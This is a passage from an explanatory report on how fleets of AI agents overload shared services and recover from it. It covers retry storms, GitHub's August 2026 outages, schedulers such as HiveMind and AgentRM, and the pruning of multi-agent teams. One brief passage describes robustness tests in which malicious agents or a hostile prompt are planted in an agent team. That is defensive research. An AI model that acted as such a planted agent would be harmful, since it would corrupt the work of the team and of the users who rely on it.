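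The load was 60% of capacity, except during a 107-second surge to 270%. The surge left a backlog of about three minutes' work. Zhang and Wang then watched for another twelve minutes at the normal load and counted how many calls from that period eventually got an answer.

| Retries | Abandoned work | Calls answered | Recovery after the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Runs on | 72–75% | 8–9 minutes |
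| Off | Cancelled | 89–91% | 6 minutes |
| On | Runs on | 0% | None within 12 minutes |
| On | Cancelled | 13–15% | None within 12 minutes |

Without cancellation, four attempts per call raised the load from 60% to about 240%. The server completed work at more than 95% of its capacity, but every result came too late for the client. With cancellation, the server stopped working for clients that had stopped waiting, but for most of the test period it completed less than 1% of the work it could have.

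The timing of the retries probably explains why the overload continued. Each retry joined the back of the queue and waited there for almost two minutes. By the time the server started to read its prompt, the client was typically less than half a second from giving up. The client then gave up, the server cancelled the work, and the next retry went to the back of the queue. Between 79% and 85% of the prompt tokens the server processed belonged to calls it later cancelled. About a quarter to a half of that work was already running on the graphics processor when the cancellation arrived, so the server could not stop it.

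An operator might underestimate how busy the server was, because vLLM's standard counter includes a prompt only once the model has produced the first word of its answer. The counter therefore missed a third to a half of the prompt tokens processed. Software that uses it to decide how many machines to add would add too few.

Two other models also failed to recover when clients retried, with or without cancellation. Despite retries, all three models recovered from a smaller surge, which left 54 seconds of work, and two recovered from a medium one, which left 107 seconds. Zhang and Wang ran each case only once, but the results fit the calculations of Alvaro and colleagues, in which systems start failing to recover when the queue takes about as long to clear as clients will wait.

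They then tried controls that keep retries from becoming new work. A retry budget refuses retries once they exceed a set share of first attempts, in these runs 10%. Coalescing connects a retry to the work already under way for the same call, so the server doesn't start that work again. The table shows calls that arrived at least two minutes after the surge and calls from the surge itself. The rows come from separate sets of runs.

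| Control | Later calls answered within two minutes | Surge calls answered at all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 51–53% |
| Retry budget | 78–82% | 51–54% |
| Retry budget and immediate cancellation | 99% | 51–53% |
| Coalescing | 83–90% | 100% |
| Coalescing and cancellation after ten seconds | 89% | 100% |

Coalescing suits an agent that needs the answer to finish its job, even if the answer comes late. A budget with cancellation is better for a chat service whose users have left. Combining coalescing with immediate cancellation failed because the work had already been cancelled by the time a retry arrived to join it.

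The order in which the server took waiting calls also mattered, as the account by Farahbakhsh and colleagues would suggest. With cancellation and a limit of 100 calls in progress, the server did not recover when it took the oldest calls first, but when it took the newest first, it recovered and answered 93 to 94% of the surge calls.

The experiment used synthetic prompts and a single server, and its clients kept sending new calls regardless of how many were still waiting. An agent usually waits for one answer before making its next call, which limits the queue. This server would need about 330 waiting calls to reach a delay of two minutes, so forty agents with one call each couldn't cause the same collapse, but several hundred could. If the agents waited only ten seconds for an answer, 28 waiting calls would be enough.

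### What the remedies cost in normal running

A 10% retry budget limits the load to 1.1 times its normal level, which raises the stable limit to 91% of capacity, from 25% with four attempts and no budget. AWS's libraries use a retry budget that adjusts itself. As AWS's *Retry behavior* explains, each retry takes tokens from a store and successful requests put tokens back, so when most requests fail, the tokens run out and retries stop.

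A retry budget does almost no harm in normal running, because if 1% of requests fail, the client can retry all of them. It does more harm during a brief fault that would otherwise be harmless. If 30% of requests fail for a few seconds, a 10% budget allows a retry for only a third of them, although most retries might have succeeded. An agent that hasn't saved its progress may have to start over after one refused retry. The budget also has to apply to the whole fleet at one point, such as a proxy that all agents share, because three layers with separate 10% budgets can still raise the load by a third.

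Exponential backoff makes a client wait longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four. Engineers add a random delay, called jitter, because clients that failed at the same moment would otherwise all retry together. Backoff slows recovery from small faults, since a client may still be waiting after the service has recovered.

Backoff also spreads out attempts without reducing how many each client may make. The clients in Zhang and Wang's experiment paused for a random time before each retry, and the server collapsed anyway, probably because three seconds of waiting is very little compared with a three-minute backlog. Farahbakhsh and colleagues find that backoff ends a retry storm if the waits keep growing until the server has cleared its queue, which could leave an agent idle for minutes.

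Operators refused or dropped some requests (load shedding) in more than half of the incidents that Huang and colleagues surveyed. A less drastic option is to do less work on each request. For example, Google Search searches a smaller part of its index when it is overloaded, according to Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*.

Admission control sheds load automatically by limiting how many requests may be in progress at once, but the right limit is hard to choose. Zhang and Wang first allowed 338 calls, as many as their server could answer within the two-minute timeout, and the server recovered in only half of the runs. With a limit of 100, it recovered every time, as quickly as their test could register, but it answered only 41% of the surge calls, fewer than with no limit. A low limit also turns away calls in ordinary bursts that the server could have handled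 with a short delay. A fleet's operator can reduce the loss by refusing new jobs before refusing calls from agents that are nearly finished, since a job that hasn't started has no work to lose.

A circuit breaker is a switch that stops requests to a failing service and later tests whether the service has recovered. When half of the recent requests have failed, for example, the breaker opens and immediately rejects further requests. After a pause it lets a few through, and if they succeed, it closes again. An open breaker interrupts the feedback loop more completely than a retry budget, because it stops even first attempts. But if only one of ten machines behind a service is broken, a badly set breaker may also cut off the nine that work.

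A breaker also gives the system a second mode that it rarely uses. Brooker objects to all rules that change during an overload because they create such modes, which engineers find hard to reason about. Agents add further uncertainty, since an agent that gets an immediate error may switch to another tool and send the load there.

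## What do GitHub's outages of August 2026 show?

GitHub, a Microsoft company, hosts code for 225 million users, and many coding agents depend on it. An agent typically saves its changes as commits, proposes them in a pull request and waits while a service called GitHub Actions runs the tests. If GitHub fails, fleets of agents that belong to different companies and use different models can all stop at once. GitHub's availability report for August 2026 covers five incidents, three of them overloads.

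### How much of the load comes from agents

Monthly commits on GitHub rose from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion by August, according to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026). At that growth rate, about 20% a month, a component's load would go from 80% of its capacity to 100% in about five weeks.

In its availability report for May, GitHub (2026) attributes its traffic growth "in large part" to AI-assisted and agentic work. ITPro's *The GitHub outage explained* reports that GitHub started work in October 2025 to raise its capacity tenfold and realised in February that it would need a thirtyfold increase. ITPro also quotes an executive at APIContext who expects commits to rise by 1,400% from 2025 to 2026, mostly because of AI tools.

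GitHub does not state in its reports what share of the August peaks agents caused. "AI-assisted" work includes work by people who accept suggestions in an editor, and the number of commits is only a rough guide to load, since a commit may start one short test or hundreds. GitHub also had overloads before agents were common. Its *An update on recent service disruptions* (2022) explains that in March 2022, peak load used up the connections to a shared database and blocked all writes.

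### 6 August: a routine deployment

One part of GitHub Actions turns events, such as a new commit, into jobs, which machines called runners then carry out. In its availability report for August, GitHub (2026) says engineers deployed a routine update to the part that creates jobs. Replacing the running copies briefly reduced capacity at one site, and traffic moved to the other sites. Those sites were already close to their limits, so they became overloaded too. Engineers undid the update and confirmed that its contents were not at fault.

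The service had little headroom partly because it still ran in GitHub's own data centres rather than in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. GitHub (2026) explains in its report for July that it had not prioritised moving the service because the service could queue work when something went wrong. But the queue became the main problem.

Pingoru's *GitHub Outage History* (2026), an archive of GitHub's status messages, reports that at the peak, 71% of runs failed and 75% of the rest were more than five minutes late. Only about 7% ran normally. Engineers added capacity and let in fewer new events, and the core services recovered at 17:00 UTC, about two hours after the start. The outage continued for seven more hours because of an old bug. Runners received jobs that were no longer valid and kept retrying them instead of taking valid ones. Queued jobs can time out, so a longer queue probably contained more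 invalid jobs, which would explain why GitHub calls the backlog self-amplifying.

More runners would probably have become stuck in the same way. Engineers ended this second stage by changing the software so that runners stopped trying to get invalid jobs. The queues were empty around midnight.

The success rate overstated the recovery because it counted only runs that had started. At 22:18, 97% of those runs were succeeding, but GitHub was still holding back many of the events that should have started others. Less than two hours earlier, it had been processing only about 15% of the events that start runs. Some events were permanently lost, and users had to repeat the actions that had caused them. If a lost event should have started an agent's tests, the agent would be left waiting for results from a run that never started.

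### 17 August: a traffic peak and two kinds of retries

On 17 August, a new traffic peak at a data centre in the central United States triggered an outage. Services there use helper programs, called sidecars, to handle their network traffic. A sidecar reached its limit on simultaneous requests, and no extra copies started because the scaling rule monitored only the main service. Requests backed up until four load balancers, which distribute traffic between machines, also reached their limits. This slowed authentication, which many services share. At the peak, about 20% of web and API requests and about half of code downloads failed.

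Engineers moved some traffic to a second site in Northern Virginia. GitHub (2026) states in its incident report that this site served the traffic successfully but also had a retry storm. Surfing Complexity's *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* points out that two kinds of retries made the outage worse. GitHub's own systems repeated failed requests and overloaded the internal load balancers. Slow replies also triggered a bug in the code editor VS Code, which repeatedly requested the tokens that give access to Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant. Token requests rose from 7,000–9,000 a second to 70,000–100,000 a second.

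If retries can multiply the load by ten, Huang and colleagues' rule for the stable limit implies that the token service is safe only below about 10% of its capacity.

Engineers paused the load-balancing software on the four saturated machines, which helped immediately, and most services were back by 16:36. The token service did not recover until 21:02. To stop its retry storm, engineers reduced retries at the gateway and refused token requests, then gradually let the traffic back in.

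The editor's retries came from ordinary client code, not from a model deciding to try again. GitHub does not report whether agents' own decisions added to the load.

### 20 August: agents finish, but their results are late

Copilot's cloud agent works on coding tasks without the user's computer. GitHub stores the status and results of these tasks in a database run by a cloud provider. On 20 August, one region of that database failed, and reading and writing became slow.

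A fixed number of processes write the status updates, with some spare capacity for slow writes. Suppose there are 100 processes, each writing one update at a time, and a write takes 10 milliseconds. They can write 10,000 updates a second, so if 5,000 arrive each second, utilisation is 50%. If writes slow to 30 milliseconds, capacity falls to about 3,300 updates a second and utilisation rises to 150%, although no process has failed and no extra work has arrived.

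Engineers tried to move the database to another region, but a storage setting delayed the move and the first attempts had no effect. They then forced the failed region offline. Writes were still slow in the new region, so the backlog remained until engineers added processing capacity and the provider's region gradually recovered. The incident lasted almost ten hours. GitHub mentions no retry storm or other effect that prolonged the backlog after the database recovered.

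All the agents' tasks finished and no work was lost, but at the worst point 37.5% of the measured status activity was affected. A scheduler that treats a missing status as a failure could start the same job twice, as in the case Jarmak describes. GitHub does not report any duplicates.

### 26 August: a database near its limit

A burst of events arrived during the daily peak on 26 August, when a database that Actions shares with other services was already near its limit. The database's main server, which handles all writes, became saturated. New runs then failed to start or waited in the queue.

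Engineers switched to a replica, but this helped only briefly. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick thoughts on GitHub Actions Aug 26 incident*, asks whether the new main server was overwhelmed in the same way as the old one. GitHub does not say, but a server of the same size under the same load would probably fail too.

GitHub's limits on incoming work were about 10% too high to protect the database. There was no automatic circuit breaker, so engineers had to lower the limits by hand. Together with restarts, this restored the service's core health at 15:45. The engineers then raised the limits slowly between 15:54 and 17:22 to avoid overloading the database again. The queue was empty at 17:40, so this deliberately slow recovery took up most of the incident.

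What sustained the overload is less clear. GitHub has promised to limit how often the service falls back to the main server when a replica is behind. These fallbacks could create a feedback loop, because a busy database can cause replicas to fall behind, which sends more work to the main server. GitHub does not confirm that this happened on 26 August.

Hochstein notes that engineers sometimes have to make a service worse for its users so that it can recover. Blocking the less important requests first would reduce the harm, but engineers need to build the controls for this before an incident. GitHub was already deploying some improvements to the same part of Actions when the database failed.

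### 27 August: one model provider fails

The last incident was caused by a fault at a model provider, not by an overload of GitHub. Copilot lets users choose between models from several providers, and at the peak more than half of the requests for the affected model, Kimi K3, failed. Other models kept working, and so did Copilot's automatic setting, which sent requests to a different model.

Copilot had no second supplier of Kimi K3 in reserve. The fault ended after about two hours, when the provider fixed it, and nothing suggests that retries prolonged it. Switching models works only if the alternatives don't fail at the same time. On 28 October, a problem with an upstream provider affected six Copilot models at once, five of them GPT models.

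### The repairs GitHub promised

| Incident | More capacity or better scaling | Limits on load and retries | Failover and clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 August | Headroom and autoscaling; deployments that don't reduce capacity | Better load shedding; no endless retries of invalid jobs | Automatic recovery of stuck runners |
| 17 August | Scaling rules that include sidecars | Review of retry limits and backoff; a fix for VS Code | Stronger safeguards for regional failover |
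| 20 August | Status processing that copes with a slow database | None listed | No storage setting that delays failover; a tested list of fallback regions |
| 26 August | More efficient queries; scaling work already under way | An automatic circuit breaker; fewer fallbacks to the main server | A faster way to clear stuck runs |
| 27 August | Possible backup capacity for Kimi K3 | None listed | None listed |

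After the first two outages, GitHub also promised retry budgets and consistent retry limits for all traffic between its services. These measures apply more broadly than most of the repairs in the table, which protect particular components.

The narrower repairs can leave the same weakness elsewhere. After a database overload on 4 May, GitHub promised circuit breakers to pause migrations when the database was under stress, but in August the Actions database still had no circuit breaker for incoming work. On 5 May, a system that already had backoff failed to use it because the error came with a different response code. Surfing Complexity criticizes companies for spending too much effort on preventing a repeat of the last incident and too little on getting better at handling new ones.

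One result from GitHub suggests that overload protection need not reduce throughput. After GitHub improved this protection for Git, the system that stores and transfers code, it served 6.4% more traffic and the longest delay fell by 78%. GitHub doesn't explain how it made the comparison, so other changes may have contributed.

### Too little capacity, or no graceful degradation?

Vlad Fedorov, GitHub's chief technology officer, called the outages of 6 and 17 August "capacity failures at their core", because demand had outgrown components that GitHub failed to scale in time. He also wrote that no code or configuration change caused either outage, but according to the incident report for 17 August, a misconfigured scaling policy caused that day's outage. Both accounts can be true if the policy was wrong long before the traffic peak, but then GitHub had a configuration fault as well as too little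 capacity.

*GitHub Outage* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an objection by Alejandro Forero Cuervo, who has written about how Google handles overload. Forero Cuervo argues that no system has infinite capacity and that a large one will always have some overloaded parts, even when most of it is idle. In his view, the real fault is that GitHub collapsed instead of degrading gracefully. He argues that it should have rejected the least important requests, stopped clients from retrying them, and kept one customer's overload from affecting others.

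Fedorov's diagnosis explains how the overloads began. With more spare capacity in the right places, a routine deployment would not have brought down Actions, and the sidecar could have handled the peak on 17 August. Graceful degradation also can't replace adding capacity. If demand on a full system doubles and capacity stays the same, the system has to reject half the work, no matter how well it prioritizes.

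But GitHub had already more than doubled its effective capacity in the four months to June. The August outages began in components that had not kept up. Adding capacity can also cause failures. On 25 July, engineers sent traffic back to a group of cache servers that was still being enlarged. Some of the servers failed, and about 60% of Actions runs failed during that period.

The objection better explains why the outages lasted so long. On 6 August, about four-fifths of the outage came after the core services had recovered. On 17 August, retries made the token service take over four hours longer to recover than most other services. In both cases, engineers had to restrict traffic and change how clients or runners retried before the system could recover fully.

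GitHub's systems do not always collapse, however. On 13 August, a job deleting an organisation's data overwhelmed a shared database. Failures peaked at about 1% of requests and stopped on their own when the job finished.

Rejecting work also causes problems. On 6 August, the limit on incoming events helped the system recover, but some events were lost. The day before, GitHub had accidentally applied a protective rate limit too widely, which delayed every new job for Copilot's cloud agent for 52 minutes. Graceful degradation therefore requires limits that apply only to the intended work and a way to replay the work they hold back.

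Neither account explains the incidents of 20 and 27 August well, because both incidents began with a fault at an outside provider. More processing headroom would have helped on 20 August, but so would a failover that succeeded on the first attempt.

### What happened from September to November

According to Pingoru, the time GitHub spent with at least one incident open fell from 75 hours in August to 46 in September, then rose to 54 in October. These hours include minor faults as well as total outages. April had 135 hours, so August was not the worst month of the year by this measure. GitHub's own monthly reports cover fewer incidents, with two for September and eight for October.

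The best later evidence for Forero Cuervo's view comes from an incident on 19 October. A service that stores logs for Actions lost its connection to some cache servers, and all of its machines tried to reconnect at once. The surge overloaded a network link that other services also used. GitHub had installed a limit on new connections, but two months after GitHub had promised to prevent retry storms, the limit was still only recording what it would have blocked. The damage was much smaller than in August. About 5% of jobs on GitHub's runners started late, and 0.02% of runs failed. GitHub then began to enforce the limit.

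An incident on 1 October involved both problems. A change at GitHub's cloud provider sent too much traffic to one server, and faulty retries in the provider's software added more. Some regions then had too few runners, so demand moved to the others. The extra demand reached a limit there in the system that assigns jobs, and jobs waited even though runners were free. Engineers raised that limit, added runners and reduced the provider's extra requests.

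On 12 October, a resource-intensive database query disrupted several GitHub services for 50 minutes. GitHub did not finish delivering the resulting backlog of notifications until the evening, more than seven hours after the other services had recovered.

The two outages of 7 October, each about ten minutes long, happened because a replacement machine started with old records and directed writes to database servers that no longer existed. More headroom would not have prevented them. After the first outage, engineers paused the automated maintenance, but one task ran anyway and put the faulty machine back in charge. GitHub now plans to reject instructions like that machine's and keep using the last settings that worked.

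## Do agents run for maximum throughput recover worse in experiments?

GitHub's outages can't show how much high utilisation matters on its own, because the load, the software and the repairs kept changing together. An experiment could run the same fleet of agents at 50%, 80% and 95% of capacity, keep everything else constant, apply the same shock each time and measure how long goodput takes to return to normal. A search in December 2026 found no such experiment with language-model agents, though it may have missed one.

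Related experiments answer parts of the question. In some, better scheduling raised throughput and kept more agents working, so the two goals don't always conflict. But these gains came from capacity that poor coordination had been wasting, and they don't show what happens when a well-run system is filled to its limit.

### Eleven agents on one API key

After the incident of April 2026 in which 3 of 11 coding agents died, Agyemang and colleagues built a scheduler called HiveMind. The eight survivors had happened to send their requests at different moments. HiveMind is a proxy, a program that passes requests from the agents to the model API, so nobody has to change the agents' code. It has five mechanisms:

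- Admission control makes a request wait if too many others are in progress.
- Rate-limit tracking counts requests and tokens per minute and pauses agents shortly before they reach the provider's limit.
- Backpressure lowers the number of simultaneous requests when the API slows down or returns errors. A circuit breaker stops all requests for ten seconds if at least half of the last 20 failed.
- Token budgets give each agent a ceiling. At 85% the agent gets a warning, and at 100% HiveMind saves its state and stops it.
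- A priority queue runs urgent tasks first, then those likely to use the fewest tokens, and holds each task until the tasks it depends on have finished.

The backpressure rule comes from TCP, the protocol that prevents computers from flooding the internet with data. If cₜ is the number of simultaneous requests allowed at step t, then by default

cₜ₊₁ = min(Cₘₐₓ, cₜ + 0.5) if the average response arrives within a target time,

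cₜ₊₁ = max(Cₘᵢₙ, cₜ × 0.5) if responses are slower, or after an error.

Two errors reduce the limit from 8 to 2, and it then takes 12 good steps to get back to 8. Raising the limit this slowly loses some throughput after every small fault, but it keeps the agents from overloading the API again as soon as the API recovers. GitHub's engineers raised their limits slowly on 26 August for the same reason.

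HiveMind also retries failed requests after increasingly long, partly random pauses, so the agent receives a slow answer instead of an error. The paper doesn't count retrying among the five mechanisms, although it turned out to matter most.

Agyemang and colleagues tested HiveMind in seven scenarios with simulated agents and a simulated API.

| Scenario | Requests allowed per minute | Random errors per call | Agents that died without HiveMind | Agents that died with HiveMind |
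|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 agents | 50 | None | 0% | 0% |
| 10 agents | 50 | None | 100% | 10% |
| 20 agents | 50 | None | 100% | 10% |
| 50 agents | 50 | None | 100% | 0% |
| 11 agents, modelled on the incident | 60 | 13% | 73% | 18% |
| 20 agents, tight limit | 20 | 15% | 100% | 10% |
| 10 agents, sudden slowdowns | 60 | None | 100% | 0% |

With five agents, there was no contention and all of them finished. In the other scenarios, 73 to 100% of the uncoordinated agents failed, compared with 0 to 18% of those coordinated by HiveMind. The coordinated runs took longer because requests had to wait, but completed more tasks per minute.

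The size of this advantage is doubtful. A simulated agent dies at the first error it can't recover from, and none of the tested agents retry by themselves, although providers' software libraries often have their own retry rules. The simulation is also much harsher than the real incident it imitates, killing 73% of the agents instead of 27%.

The number of failed agents is also small, so differences of one or two agents mean little. A 10% failure rate among ten agents is one agent, and HiveMind lost none in the group of 50. In the scenario modelled on the incident, it lost two agents in the main test and none when the team reran the scenario for another comparison.

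The team also tested HiveMind on two real model servers running locally. All ten agents survived with and without it, because these servers queue excess requests. The test therefore shows only that the proxy adds less than 3 milliseconds per request. In an earlier run, one agent had died because HiveMind was not set to retry after a "server disconnected" error. GitHub's backoff failed in a similar way on 5 May.

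### Why retries rescued these agents

To find out which mechanisms matter, Agyemang and colleagues switched them off one at a time in the 11-agent scenario.

| Version of HiveMind | Agents that died, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0 |
| Without admission control | 0 |
| Without rate-limit tracking | 0 |
| Without backpressure | 1 |
| Without retries | 7 |
| Admission control only | 9 |

The team had expected admission control to be enough, but 81.8% of the agents still died when it was the only protection switched on. This is probably because the scenario's API fails 13% of calls at random, however few agents are using it. An agent that makes ten calls and never retries has a 0.87¹⁰ chance of finishing, or about 25%, so about three-quarters of such agents would die even if each had the API to itself. With up to three retries per call, 99.7% would finish.

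The comparison therefore shows that retries fix random errors, but it provides little evidence about whether admission control helps against contention. To test that, the team would have to repeat the comparison in a scenario such as the one with 20 agents and no random errors.

In Zhang and Wang's experiment, retries kept a server overloaded for the rest of the test. Calls failed because the server was too busy, so a repeated call was likely to fail too. By contrast, a repeated call in the HiveMind scenario has an 87% chance of success.

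The 11 simulated agents can have at most 11 calls waiting, while Zhang and Wang's server had hundreds. HiveMind also sends retries through the same admission control as first attempts.

Retrying failed calls can reduce the load if the alternative is to restart the job. With a 13% error rate, a ten-call job takes 11.5 calls on average if the agent repeats only the failed calls, and 23 if it starts over after every failure. This advantage would shrink if the errors came from overload. It could also shrink if several machines shared one API key and each ran its own proxy, which the team has not yet evaluated at scale.

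HiveMind's tests vary the load from 5 to 50 agents, but they don't measure recovery. The random errors continue throughout each run, so there is no period after the shock in which to time a recovery. The scenario with sudden slowdowns comes closer to measuring recovery, but its results show how many agents survived, not how long the system took to return to normal.

### Freeing the slots that stuck agents hold

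An agent can stop working without crashing. In *AgentRM*, Jianshu She (2026) examined problem reports from six frameworks for building and running agents. In one case, background tasks took every execution slot and blocked a user's message for more than six hours. In another, agents that had finished kept their slots for over 11 minutes.

AgentRM is a scheduler that serves users' messages before background work. Every five seconds, it also checks for steps that have hung for more than 30 seconds, retries them, and ends those that fail again. The table compares it with first-come, first-served scheduling in five simulated workloads.

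| Workload | Steps that hang | Steps per minute, first come first served | Steps per minute, AgentRM | Stuck steps, first come first served | Stuck steps, AgentRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5% | 5.6 | 5.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Short burst | 8% | 31.8 | 31.9 | 1 | 0 |
| High load | 10% | 14.6 | 24.5 | 29 | 7 |
| Failures in waves | 5–40% | 13.0 | 14.4 | 15 | 4 |
| Many failures | 30% | 4.1 | 11.0 | 20 | 5 |

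Throughput rose as the number of stuck steps fell because a stuck step occupies a slot without doing any work. At high load, stuck steps wasted 2,272 seconds of slot time under the simple rule and 140 seconds under AgentRM, so the scheduler in effect added capacity. When few steps hung, there was almost no slot time to free, and throughput hardly changed.

The paper reports a 168% throughput gain at high load, but by its own figures the gain there was 68%. The 168% gain was for the workload with many failures. AgentRM also didn't end the overload. At high load, 269 of 280 steps were still delayed by more than 30 seconds, compared with 277 under the simple rule.

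Some of the benefit is built into the simulation, which gives a hung step a 50% chance of succeeding when AgentRM retries it. The simulation also identifies which steps have hung, while a real scheduler has to infer this. A coding agent waiting for a long test run may look like a stuck one, and ending it by mistake throws away its work.

The workload with waves of failures resembles a series of shocks, since the failure rate swings between 5% and 40% over ten minutes. On this workload, AgentRM cut the 95th-percentile step delay from 90 seconds to 43. But this figure covers the whole run, so it doesn't show how quickly the system recovered after each wave.

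### Do agents ask for more than a machine can do?

Agents can cause overloads themselves by starting too many tools at once. In *PeakBench*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models account for a machine's limits. They built 300 workflows from a catalogue of about 1,200 tools and measured how long the tools ran and how much processor time, memory and other resources they used.

Eight models then received workflows with the correct order of dependencies and had to choose a start time for each tool call. A simulator replayed their schedules on a small, a medium and a large machine. Overload is the excess demand multiplied by its duration, so running at 150% of processor capacity for two seconds counts as 1.

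| Schedule | Time to finish | Overload |
|---|---|---|
| Every call starts as early as possible | 8.6 seconds | 5.9 |
| One call at a time | 15.2 seconds | 2.9 |
| Eight models that don't know the tools' resource use | 11.2–13.3 seconds | 3.5–4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, told the resource use and limits | 9.1 seconds | 2.9 |
| Best simple scheduling rule | 9.1 seconds | 2.9 |

Some calls are too big for the smaller machines even when they run alone, so no schedule can get below 2.9. Without information about resource use, all eight models exceeded this minimum. They delayed some calls, which made their schedules slower than the earliest possible one, but they often did not delay the calls that competed for the same resource.

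When Chen and colleagues gave the models each call's resource use and the machine's capacity, all eight produced faster schedules and seven reduced the overload. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the share of schedules that stayed within capacity rose from 75% to 88% when the model was given processor and memory use, but didn't rise when it was given only how long each call would take.

Here too, better scheduling improved both speed and safety. An operator may not need a clever model, since a simple rule did about as well as the best model. The rule still needs the measurements, and a fleet also needs someone to add them up, because forty agents that each stay within a machine's limits can exceed them together.

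PeakBench shows how agents can cause a surge, but not what happens afterwards. In its simulator, overload doesn't slow calls and causes no crashes or retries, so there is nothing to recover from. Chen and colleagues also derived the simulator's capacities from the loads they had measured in the workflows, not from real machines.

### Removing agents and messages

An operator can also get more work out of the same API limit by using fewer tokens on each job. Agents in a team read each other's messages, and every message uses tokens, so researchers prune teams by removing some of the message links between agents, or whole agents.

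In *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) blocked one link between agents at a time and checked whether the team's answers got worse. They used the results to train a small program that predicts which links and agents a team needs. They tested it on teams that answered knowledge questions, solved mathematics problems and wrote code.

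| Removed from the team | Tokens saved | Average accuracy | Accuracy on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 89.6% | 88.4% |
| 75% of links | 5% | 90.1% | 89.4% |
| 25% of links and 20% of agents | 25% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| 25% of links and 40% of agents | 43% | 88.7% | 81.9% |

Light pruning saved a quarter of the tokens with no loss of average accuracy. Removing links alone saved little, because every agent still did its own reasoning. The heaviest pruning lowered accuracy on code by 6.5 percentage points, or about 8 of the 124 problems. Li and colleagues suggest that writing and checking code are separate roles that complement each other. The two lower rows of the table differ by only one agent in a team of five, so one agent can make the difference between saving tokens with no average loss and a clear drop in accuracy.

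The savings also depend on removing the right links, since accuracy usually fell when the team removed links at random. The program learns from 40 sample tasks of the same kind as those it later handles, but a shock may bring different kinds of work.

In *M3Prune*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026) report similar savings for teams that answer questions about text and images. Their system used tokens 23.8% more efficiently than strong multi-agent competitors and was more accurate. They define a link as redundant if removing it doesn't lower the team's performance.

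This definition makes sense for cutting costs, but it also covers backups. If two working agents check the same code, removing one may change nothing. The second checker matters when the first one fails, which an accuracy test with healthy agents can't measure. Pruning then resembles cutting headroom, because the saving is immediate and the harm appears only after a failure.

*SafeSieve* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested economical teams under attack by adding malicious agents to teams pruned with three different methods. Average accuracy fell by 1.23 percentage points with the paper's own method, also called SafeSieve, by 2.21 with AgentDropout and by 4.59 with AgentPrune. The pruning method evidently matters, but the test included no unpruned team, so it can't show whether pruning made the teams more or less vulnerable.

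SafeSieve may protect a team because it keeps pruning links between agents while the team works. It favours links that have contributed to correct answers, usually identifies a malicious agent within 30 batches of tasks, and can then cut that agent off. This is the closest measure to a recovery time in the pruning studies, although it measures detection and not the return to normal accuracy.

*GoAgent* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) builds a team from small groups of agents instead of single agents. It used about 17% fewer tokens than the best competing method. With a hostile prompt in one agent, it still reached 89.54% accuracy, while the accuracy of competing designs such as G-Designer and ARG-Designer dropped sharply. The researchers attribute this protection to a component that filters out signals unrelated to the task. If they are right, sending fewer messages would not be enough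 to protect the team without the filter.

### A company that doubled its output

The best long-term evidence on higher throughput comes from people who work with AI tools. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

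The company reached its target in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing as they gained experience. The share of changes that were later undone didn't rise, and neither did the rate of later fixes. This is good evidence against the view that faster work must contain more mistakes.

He and colleagues did not test recovery, since they did not study how the company coped with a shock, such as an outage, before and after the increase. A steady share of reverted changes doesn't show how long faulty code stayed in use or how much damage it did. The number of reverts can also grow while the share stays the same, because there are more changes.

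The study does show that the company used up spare capacity for code review. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Automated review eventually covered more changes than human review. If a false statement in a design document spread into hundreds of changes, reviewers would have to recheck them while already handling about double their earlier workload. Less careful review could also keep the revert rate low by letting mistakes go unnoticed.

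### Experiments that cause failures on purpose

Fault injection, which means causing failures on purpose, is the obvious way to study recovery. Several teams have tried it on agents, but they usually vary the failure and not the load on the agents. *MA-Mesh* (2026) interrupts agents mid-task or corrupts their instructions and messages, and raises the share of affected agents from 20% to 60%. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) compares two models and three agent frameworks with and without faulty tools. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) describes four earlier projects that inject faults into model responses, tools or the messages between agents.

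*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) delayed a single model call by one second. A simple system with one planning agent and one coding agent then took 1.05 seconds longer on average. ChatDev, a larger team of software agents, took 48 seconds longer.

The median increase was only 13.9 seconds, so a few very long runs raised the average and made the effect of a small shock seem very large. Agents' run times vary a lot even without a fault, and a one-second delay gives the model no new information, so ordinary variation may explain much of the difference. An experiment on recovery would need many repeated runs to separate the effect of a shock from this variation.

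An experiment would also have to report the load. Jarmak cites 2024 recovery measurements by Vogel and colleagues that reversed the conclusions of earlier comparisons between software systems. The results depended on the workload, the timing of the fault and the lingering effects of earlier failures. A fleet that recovers well at 50% utilisation may therefore behave quite differently at 95%.

In an experiment on ordinary software, Huang and colleagues found that a database recovered from a shock at a lower load but not from the same shock at a higher load. This supports the claim that busier systems recover worse, and agents that share a database or an API can run into the same problem.

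Nobody seems to have measured how much agents add to recovery time. The drain-time formula offers a baseline. If a real fleet took much longer to recover than the formula predicts, the extra time would come from lost context, restarted jobs and retries. If it took less time, the scheduler had probably postponed or dropped some of the work, and the experimenters would have to count the jobs that never finished.

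## How does one agent's error spread to the others?

In an error cascade, agents build on a false statement, which can lower goodput while throughput looks normal. Unlike an overload, a cascade may spread from agent to agent without affecting the response times and error counts that operators watch.

*When Messages Go Wrong* examined 8,335 failed experimental runs with complete detection records and found that 20.7% gave no immediate sign of failure. The share was 76.2% when the fault was a message missing part of its content, because the receiving agent could still read the message and carried on.

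### When an error grows

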